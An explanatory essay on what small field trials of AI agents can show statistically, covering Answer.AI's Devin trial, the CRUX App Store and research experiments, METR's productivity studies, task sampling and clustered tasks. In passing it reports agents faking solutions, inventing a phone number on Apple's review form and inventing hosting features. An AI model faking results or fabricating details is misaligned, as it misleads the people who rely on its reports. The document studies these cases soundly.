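# What small field trials of AI agents can and cannot establish statistically

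## What a small field trial of an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. A field trial tests an agent on real work, in the place where people would use it. Companies and individual programmers run such trials to decide whether to adopt an agent. Many of these trials are small. Someone gives the agent ten or twenty tasks, counts the successes and publishes the count. How well that count measures the agent's ability depends on the number of tasks, how people chose them and who decided what counted as a success.

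### Twenty tasks for Devin

Cognition, a start-up, introduced Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer. Users gave it jobs through the chat program Slack, and it worked on them in its own computing environment. Cognition advertised a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for open-source software), and showed a video of Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The developer Carl Brown disputed the video within weeks, as TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* recounts. Detailed accounts from users were scarce.

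Husain, Flath and Whitaker, three practitioners at the AI research and development lab Answer.AI, spent a month giving the AI agent Devin their own work. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), they listed 20 tasks, with 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 results they called inconclusive.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
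| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysis of existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes to existing projects | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The team's first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, guided its user through the access settings and produced a working script in about an hour. Whitaker then used a phone to have it build a planet tracker for checking claims about past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. These results encouraged the three to widen the test, but only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded. Devin got stuck parsing web pages while collecting an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature that compared users' entries with a database, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

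Some details of the list affect what the count means. The 20 tasks include the first two, whose success led to the larger trial. Another task was to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which does not support that. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that Railway lacks. The team scored this task as inconclusive.

Three of the 14 failures involved nbdev, a notebook-based programming tool that is very important at Answer.AI. Two more were attempts at much the same job. Devin failed to match the colour themes of two styling packages, then failed to make the minimal example theme the team asked for instead.

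The scoring also took some judgement. The third success was research into building a bot for the chat service Discord. The code that came with it was not fully correct, but the user wanted only the general idea and counted it as a success. On a time-tracking app, Devin also produced useful notes with code that did not work, but that task counted as a failure. Both verdicts are defensible because the user had asked for different things, but another grader could easily have changed the number of successes by one or two.

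Husain and colleagues wrote that they could find no pattern to predict which tasks would work. In their table, none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded. This may be a pattern, but there are too few tasks to distinguish it from bad luck.

News sites turned the count into a rate. Tangermann's *Blame Devin* reported a success rate of "just 15 percent", while the 85% in TweakTown's headline adds the three inconclusive results to the failures. Both figures describe 20 tasks at one company, on a 2024 version of Devin, though they read like general properties of the product. Cognition has since rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that did not exist at the time of the trial. In 2026 The Decoder relayed Cognition's figure that Devin writes 89% of the company's own code, which does not measure how often Devin succeeds at tasks. The trial is out of date as evidence about today's agents,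 but it remains a good worked example because the team published every task and its reasons for every verdict, which few others do.

### Why teams test agents on their own work

A benchmark is a fixed, public set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, used to compare systems. Benchmarks for coding agents existed in 2024, and Devin had a score on one of them, but the Answer.AI team still wanted to test Devin itself, which is typical. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people about how they judge AI models. About 82% had tested models informally, most often on tasks from their own work, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly all of them daily users of AI, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public, but they do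 show that informal testing is common among the people most likely to publish a trial.

Companies that run agents do much the same. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that 15 had no benchmark, even in the loose sense of a curated task set with expected outputs. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions with live users. Of the 31 practitioners who answered a survey question about methods, 74% had people check the agent's output. The paper draws three reasons for these practices from the interviews. Regulated fields lack public data, and teams there spent months collecting and labelling their own. No standard test fits when every client has its own tools. Quick automatic checks are also rare outside programming, so a team whose agent handles insurance approvals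 may learn of a mistake only when the approval is delayed or money is lost.

Much of this testing is casual. According to *AlphaEval* (2026), developers did the testing as a side task at 70% of 27 AI product companies, about a quarter of the companies had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product.

A field trial tests an agent on work that nobody prepared for testing. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks from work that someone has already finished, and write down exactly what a solution must do. Real requests are vaguer, and some, like the Railway deployment, are based on a mistake. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores can be too high, because developers can train for any task specified precisely enough to score and because test questions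 leak into training data. They argue that scores can also be too low, when a CAPTCHA or rate limit unrelated to the skill being tested stops an agent that could otherwise do the job.

Small trials also let people watch an agent closely. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention and cost about $1,000. From the logs, they learned that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have recorded.

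That experiment consisted of a single task, which was enough to test whether an agent could do such a thing at all, because one success shows that it can. The Answer.AI count bears on how often an agent succeeds on ordinary work, and estimating that takes many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that measuring average performance requires large samples, while showing a best case takes only a few attempts with plenty of resources. A 20-task trial falls between the two, since it is small enough for someone to read every log, yet people quote its result as an average.

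Field tests differ in how closely they match real use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines field testing as studying what happens when people use an application in realistic settings. It distinguishes this from model testing, which uses prompts fixed beforehand, and from red teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. In its own pilot, NIST gave field testers scenarios such as planning a meal or a trip. The Answer.AI tasks were closer to real use because the testers wanted the results.

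### The terms

A task is one piece of work that someone gives the agent, and a run is one attempt at it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a single attempt, which is easy to confuse with the field trial as a whole. Agents are inconsistent, so runs of the same task can have different results. An agent might complete one task on 90% of runs and another on half of them, and it may fail a task today that it passed yesterday. Husain and colleagues give only one verdict per task, so readers can't tell from their list which of the 14 failures Devin would have repeated on a fresh attempt.

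The success rate is the share of tasks of a stated kind that the agent *would* complete to a stated standard. It can't be observed directly, and a count such as three out of 20 is only an estimate of it. NIST's *New Report* similarly distinguishes a benchmark's accuracy on its fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider population is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Anyone using a field trial to decide about next month's work needs to know the rate across the wider population of tasks.

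A confidence interval is a range of values around the estimate, computed from the data. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. The interval around 3 of 20 includes the success rates of both a nearly useless agent and one that completes about a third of its tasks.

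A significance test starts with a hypothesis, such as that an agent completes half of all tasks of a given kind. The tester assumes that the hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions are true, then works out how often chance would produce a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one. This frequency is the P value. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is at or below a cut-off chosen in advance, usually 5%.

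People often misread a P value as the probability that the hypothesis is true, or a large P value as confirmation of the hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues point out that a large P value often means only that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses. The second mistake is the one to watch for in a trial with 20 tasks, because the results may fit a vendor's claim and fit a much more modest one just as well.

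Power is the chance, calculated before the trial, that the test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference is real. When power is low, the test will probably find no significant difference whether or not the agent's performance differs from the claim, so the team learns very little from that result. Power is useful for planning a trial, but the confidence interval is a better guide to interpreting the results.

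### Random and systematic error

All of these tools deal with random error, the part of the result due to luck, such as which jobs happened to arise that month and how each run went. Random error can raise the count in one trial and lower it in another, and more tasks reduce it. Systematic error comes from the way people set up the trial, and it shifts the result in the same direction every time the trial is repeated. Adding tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for it.

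Surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States show that a large survey can be less accurate than a small one, because their estimates could later be checked against official records. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of these surveys in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. One recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval too narrow to see on a chart. Another survey recruited about 1,000 people by postal address and gave tablets to those without internet access. Its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey was at one point no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

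People without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, made up too small a share of the Facebook sample, and the organisers did not correct for education. This was only part of the cause, because another large survey did correct for education and its estimate was still far too high. Bradley and colleagues measure this kind of error as a correlation between whether a person's answer gets into the data and what that answer is. Random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, which matters because even a slight correlation can make the estimate from a very large sample badly wrong.

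The same idea applies to agent trials, where the correlation to worry about is between a task's inclusion in the trial and the agent's ability to do it. A team that hands over jobs it has been putting off will tend to see more failures than it would with its ordinary work, and a vendor choosing tasks for a demonstration will see fewer.

The Answer.AI list contains both random error and bias. Devin might well have scored one success or six on another month's 20 tasks, just by chance. The bias comes from the first two tasks. If a team scales up its testing only after a promising start, and then counts that start, its trials will contain early successes more often than its work in general does, which raises the count.

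Whether the nbdev failures distort the trial's result depends on which company is using it. Answer.AI relies on nbdev, so an agent that cannot handle it is a worse agent for Answer.AI. For a company that has never used nbdev, those three tasks lower the success count for an irrelevant reason, and 200 tasks chosen in the same way would lower the success rate just as much.

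## Deciding what claim the trial should support

Whether a trial like Answer.AI's is good enough depends on what the team wants to conclude from it, so the team should decide that before choosing tasks. Most conclusions people draw from agent trials fall into five kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the trial needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent can publish an iPhone app | One success, with a full record of the run and of any help |
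| Rate | It fixes 60% of our bug reports | A sample from a stated population of tasks, with every attempt counted |
| Comparison | It fixes more of them than our present agent | Both agents on the same tasks, with the same budget and grading |
| Time saving | Our developers finish sooner with it | Working times with and without the agent, including time spent checking and repairing its work |
| Safety | It damages our data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | Thousands of runs, and someone who looks for damage in each |

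Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support another. An agent could fix most bug reports and still slow developers down, if they need longer to check its fixes than to write their own. In the Answer.AI table, a task that wasted several hours counts as one failure, the same as a task abandoned after five minutes. A run that counts as a success may also have done some damage.

### What one success can establish

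An existence claim needs only one case, such as the App Store success. The task doesn't have to be typical, and it can even be one the testers picked because they expected the agent to succeed, although that would ruin an estimate of the success rate. The other four claims are about what happens across many tasks, so they need a sample and a description of the tasks it represents.

One success says very little about the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its runs at some task, and the result of one run doesn't affect the next. It fails *n* runs in a row with probability 0.9 to the power *n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one run, 41% for five and 88% for 20. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

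| Success rate per run | At least one success in 1 run | In 5 runs | In 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent that nearly always fails can easily succeed once in 20 attempts. If the testers planned a single run and it succeeded, the result is compatible with any success rate from 5% upwards (a one-sided 95% limit). If it was the only success in 20 runs, the lower limit falls to about 0.3%.

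Reliability is much harder to show. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test of whether agents can do a task 20 times in a row. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would succeed 20 times in a row only 12% of the time.

Failed attempts don't refute an existence claim, but establishing one requires a grader who can recognise a real success. For example, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, did disclose its attempts. It submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

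Acceptance shows that an AI-written paper can pass workshop review. It is weaker evidence that the system can do good research, because reviewers make mistakes. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If reviewers accepted one bad paper in ten, a system that writes only bad papers would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance from 20 submissions.

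### The argument for very small trials

Kapoor and colleagues defend trials with only one or a few tasks, which they call open-world evaluations. The agent works on a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they judge the result mainly by reading the logs.

Some people care more about an agent's best performance than its average, because an ability that now takes a large budget and some human help may soon be cheap and common. Companies and governments can use the time before then to prepare.

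Large samples make it hard to give an agent the money and human help it needs to do its best. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Repeating that hundreds of times would be too expensive, so benchmark designers set much smaller budgets, and a low score may partly reflect the budget. Similarly, a person can solve one CAPTCHA for an agent but can't stand by for hundreds of tasks.

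The research group Epoch AI welcomed this kind of testing in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). It suggested using professions' existing standards for judging work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions. It also argued for keeping narrower reasoning tests, since an agent may fail at a long task for any of several reasons and a narrow test can help to separate them.

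### The App Store experiment

Kapoor and colleagues run such trials in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The iPhone app trial was the project's first. Coding benchmarks already existed, so the team asked for a simple app and focused on the paperwork (certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms) and Apple's review.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that connects a model to tools and keeps it working). It had a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setup took about eight hours of people's time and $50. The team did two dry runs, stopping before submission, and fixed the faults they exposed. The team also told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

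In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, of which development and submission accounted for $25. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had finished its review, and these checks accounted for nearly all the rest. Partway through the wait, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

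People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, such as its block on automated clicks in two-factor login windows, or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the team had already given it.

The invented phone number was a separate error. The agent had asked for help with the login details but not for a phone number. Apple approved the app despite the false number. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their warning about avoidable requests may have encouraged the agent to make up the number. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

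One run was enough for the team's purpose, which was to find out whether app stores should prepare for a flood of submissions by agents. Spammers don't need a high success rate. At $25 an attempt, an agent that got through one time in ten would cost about $250 per published app, excluding the cost of waiting for the review. A company that wanted an agent to release its own apps would need to know much more, including how the agent responds to a rejection. The experiment couldn't test that because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections.

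### Limits of the argument

Kapoor and colleagues concede that small field trials can't rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. They also accept that a best-case success may be weak evidence about a typical attempt.

In November 2026, the foundation behind OpenClaw released ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks such as work on emails and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents built on the leading models fail to fully complete about four in ten of these tasks. This is consistent with the App Store result, because an agent can get an app published once and still be unreliable with spreadsheets.

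Allowing human help complicates even existence claims, because it can be hard to say what the agent did by itself. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked two coding agents to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and faked solutions. With human guidance, one of them succeeded. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that an agent can do this with human guidance. Some cases are unclear even with good records. Kapoor and colleagues counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, but they admit that this was a judgement call.

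People can also disagree about a success when nobody said beforehand what it would show. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, which impressed people who wanted to know whether agents can work productively for days on a well-defined job. Others who tried it complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", a beginner's usual first program, without extra set-up. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a success would show, and doing so would have avoided much of this argument.

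### What one failure can establish

A failure is weaker evidence than a success when the question is whether an agent can do a task at all. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time can do the task, but it will usually fail a single run. Even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails one run in 20 on average. Saying that an agent *can't* do a task means that every attempt would fail, including attempts with a larger budget or better instructions, and no number of failed runs proves that.

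In the later CRUX experiment, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their answer. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

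Two failures in two runs are compatible with any success rate up to 78% (a one-sided 95% limit, if the rate is the same for both questions), so the count alone is almost no evidence. The logs and reviews are far more useful. Both agents had sensible initial ideas but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The team repeated one of the two projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. That agent spent its budget too fast rather than too slowly, but it also ran weak experiments and found nothing new. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the failures because the problems were so similar in each run.

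A poor set-up is harder to rule out. A fault in OpenClaw reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each time the agent lost some of its working memory. Before the experiment, two-thirds of the co-authors who answered a survey thought the scaffold's limits might explain a failure. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, along with the core team's known doubts about runaway self-improvement in AI.

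The title of the team's essay on the experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is therefore broader than its evidence, though the essay calls the findings tentative. The runs establish only that two models, in the scaffolds used, didn't produce an acceptable paper on these questions in six days.

The same runs also support the existence claim that agents can run hundreds of experiments and repair their own computing environments with little human help. People stepped in only for matters such as the OpenClaw fault, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 co-authors who gave a forecast had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

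A failure is more informative when a partial score shows how close the agent came. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test in which agents tried to match the improvement from one recent training technique invented by people. The best attempt achieved 15% of that improvement, well short of a match, but the test covered only one technique.

A team that chooses a very small trial runs fewer tasks but spends more time reading logs. The CRUX team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of its research experiment. One run from that experiment, which *Transect* (2026) re-examines, contained 13 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and 89% of them came from work that the agent had passed to subagents.

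### Writing the claim down

Before the trial, the team should write down which agent it will test, which tasks the claim covers, what counts as success, what help people may give, and which decision depends on the result. The table lists these for the App Store experiment and for an invented trial with 20 tasks.

| | App Store experiment | Invented 20-task trial |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Existence | Rate |
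| Agent version | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, on a virtual Mac | The product, model version and settings on the day the trial starts |
| Task population | One simple app, from first line of code to publication | Bug reports on the billing system that a developer expects to fix within a day |
| Standard of success | The app is live in the App Store | A maintainer accepts the fix without rewriting it |
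| Help allowed | Steps that Apple reserves for people, CAPTCHAs and crashes; the team counts other help against the agent | One answer to one question per task |
| Decision | Whether app stores should prepare for submissions by agents | Whether to send every such report to the agent first |

The hypothetical team can then write its claim as one sentence: "This version of the agent, with at most one answer from us per task, fixes at least a stated share of small billing bugs well enough for a maintainer to accept." The team should set that share at the point where its decision would change, and must do so before seeing any results. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, or someone adds a few bugs from another system, the sentence no longer describes what the team tested.

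## Choosing the tasks and the people

To support a claim about small billing bugs, a trial has to use tasks that represent them. When people pick the tasks themselves, their hopes and doubts about the agent affect the choice, even if they try to be fair. Drawing the tasks at random prevents this and takes very little effort.

### Drawing tasks at random

The team starts by listing every open bug report on the billing system, before anyone has seen the agent work. Knowing what the agent does well could influence which reports people remember to include.

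Next, the team writes down which reports are eligible, clearly enough that two people would pick the same ones. The claim in the invented trial covers reports that a developer expects to fix within a day, so a developer has to estimate how long each report on the list would take to fix. Each exclusion narrows the claim, so if the team leaves out vague reports because the agent might misunderstand them, the result won't apply to vague reports. Impossible requests should stay in too, if the agent would receive them in ordinary use.

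Suppose 120 reports are eligible: 60 about invoices, 36 about payments and 24 about tax. A random draw of 20 from the whole list has about a 5% chance of including one tax report or none. The team can avoid this with stratified sampling, which here means randomly drawing one report in six from each group, for ten invoice reports, six payment reports and four tax reports. If the team instead draws ten tax reports to study them more closely, it must weight each group's success rate by that group's share of the list when calculating the overall rate.

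Finally, the team freezes the list by saving a dated copy before the first run. Every task on it counts, whatever happens. If a colleague fixes one of the bugs before the agent gets to it, the team takes the next report from a reserve list, drawn at the same time as the main one, and notes the swap.

Even a complete list of open reports can misrepresent the mix of bugs that arrive, because hard bugs stay open longer. If easy and hard bugs arrive equally often, but developers fix easy ones in two days and hard ones in 20, about 91% of the open reports on a typical day will be hard. An agent that fixes 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones would fix half of the bugs that arrive, but only about 25% of those on the list. A team that plans to send every new report to the agent should therefore sample reports as they arrive, or sample from all reports from a recent period, including those since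 fixed. For fixed bugs, the agent must work on the old version of the code, without access to the fix.

### How hand-picked tasks bias the count

Tasks that someone picks because they look difficult will lower the success rate. They help show where an agent fails, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how often it will succeed next month. Picking tasks because they are interesting creates a bias that is harder to correct for, since it could raise or lower the success rate. An unusual job may be unlike anything in the model's training data, while a small, tidy project that someone has always wanted to try may suit an agent very well.

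Counting early successes in the results, as the Answer.AI team did, raises the reported success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 15% of tasks, and a team runs a full trial only if the first two tasks succeed. If the team counts those two among its 20 tasks, it will report 4.7 successes on average (2 + 18 × 0.15), or 23.5%. Treating the first two as a pilot and excluding them from the results removes this bias.

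### METR's first experiment

The best evidence on how the choice of tasks and people affects a field trial comes from two experiments by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Both measured how long developers took to complete tasks with and without AI, rather than how often an agent succeeded alone, but trials of agents face much the same selection problems.

The first experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, splitting any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided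 whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks. The tasks done with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Asking people how much an agent helps them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

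Listing the tasks before the coin flip kept the amount of work roughly the same in both groups. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise such counts without anyone getting more done, for example if developers split one change into several.

The forecasts also helped to correct for bad luck in the draw. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder: developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

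log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast time without AI. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the variation left over. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, so adjusting for the forecasts removed nearly half of the slowdown. With only ten tasks in each group, chance differences in difficulty between the groups will usually be larger, so forecasts matter even more.

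The coin flip made the comparison fair for the tasks on the lists, but the developers had chosen what to list. One developer said the tasks were typical work "sampled from the small end." The result therefore applies to short tasks in mature projects, done by people who know the code very well. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might considerably speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

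The task lists did not stay completely fixed either. Developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard, and failed to finish another 13. Becker and colleagues found no sign that the ban on AI had caused the deliberate drops, and developers who left no tasks unfinished had a similar slowdown, of 21%. A team measuring a success rate can't drop tasks for being too hard, because those may be the failures it is trying to count.

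### The tasks that developers kept back

METR began the second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, each holding the code of one project. The design was nearly the same as in the first study, except that METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
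|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second study's estimates suggest that AI now saves time, but both intervals also include a small slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an unreliable signal because many developers by then disliked working without AI so much that they avoided the experiment or kept some of their tasks out of it. The intervals don't reflect this problem.

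In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any job that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed the tasks most likely to show a large saving, as well as the developers who expected the most from AI. The lower pay probably made this problem worse. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the time that AI saves these developers.

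Selection also continued after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks in the group without AI, working by hand looks faster than it is, and the time AI saves is again underestimated. Time was also hard to measure because developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running.

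More tasks would not have corrected this error, just as more responses would not have corrected the error in the Facebook survey on vaccination. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks in ten and 50% on the other three. The average saving is 18.5%. If developers keep every task with a 50% saving out of the trial, it will estimate 5%, whether it has 800 tasks or 80,000.

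A blogger writing as TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's published data to roughly estimate the bias. The saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the saving to about 20%. Plausible assumptions about the missing tasks can therefore more than triple the estimate, but the 20% figure is not a correction, because TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and nobody has data on those tasks.

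Records of everyday AI use have the opposite bias, because they contain only the tasks people chose to give to AI. One estimate from chatbot transcripts is that using Claude saves people 80% of their time on a task. METR (2026) argues that applying this figure to whole categories of work probably overstates the gain. The queries people bring to Claude may not be typical of other tasks in the same category.

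One way to stop people from withholding tasks is to give everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the trial studied only one task, the result may not hold for the participants' other work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects to assigned tasks in general because they don't show whether developers get more of their own work done.

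Trials on developers' own work have a different weakness, their small size. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cites two such trials, with 16 and 19 participants.

A team testing an agent can avoid much of this trouble by drawing tasks from its shared list of reports instead of asking each developer to volunteer them. If a developer refuses to hand over a drawn task, the team should record the refusal and the reason.

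### Tasks that succeed or fail together

Suppose a company has 50 repositories and wants to know how an agent would do across all of them, but it tests the agent in only five. If the agent can't run the tests in one of those five, it will probably fail most of the tasks there. A group of tasks that tend to succeed or fail together is a cluster, and 20 tasks from a few clusters carry less information than 20 tasks drawn from the whole company. The effective sample size is the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise estimate:

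effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

*n* is the number of tasks and *m* is the number of tasks in each cluster, which the formula assumes is the same for every cluster. ICC is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same cluster. It is 0 if sharing a cluster makes no difference, and 1 if tasks in the same cluster always have the same result.

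The formula follows from the variance of the success rate, which measures how much the rate would vary between repeated trials. For independent tasks, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true success rate. In a cluster of *m* tasks, each task is correlated with *m* − 1 others, and each correlation adds ICC times the variance that the task contributes by itself. Together, these correlations multiply the total variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, which is called the design effect. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

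With 20 tasks in five repositories, *m* is 4. If the ICC is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the 20 tasks provide about as much information as 10.5 independent ones. The table gives the effective sample size for other arrangements of 20 tasks.

| Repositories × tasks in each | ICC 0.04 | ICC 0.3 | ICC 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 × 2 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 11.5 |
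| 5 × 4 | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 × 10 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 × 20 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Adding repositories helps more than adding tasks. At an ICC of 0.3, doubling the trial to 40 tasks in the same five repositories raises the effective sample size only from 10.5 to 12.9, and it could never exceed 16.7 (5 divided by 0.3), however many tasks were added from those five. Spreading the original 20 tasks over ten repositories raises it to 15.4 without adding runs.

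What counts as a cluster depends on the claim. The billing team makes a claim about one system and draws tasks from all of it, so it doesn't need to correct for having tested only one repository. If it wants to predict next year's results, however, it has to consider when the bugs were reported, because several reports from the same month may come from one faulty update, and next year's bugs will have other causes.

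The values 0.04 and 0.74 in the table come from real benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision an evaluation loses when its tasks come from few sources. The value of 0.74 is for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. A model that can solve one version of a template can usually solve the others. Drawing 100 problems from ten templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals then contained the true score only about half the time.

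The repository a task comes from matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. Across 129 AI systems, the typical ICC was about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark, while 40 tasks from eight repositories were at least as informative as a random draw. An ICC of 0.3 is pessimistic for ordinary repositories like these, but it may still be reasonable for near-copies of one task, or for a company where some projects depend on an unusual tool that the agent can't handle.

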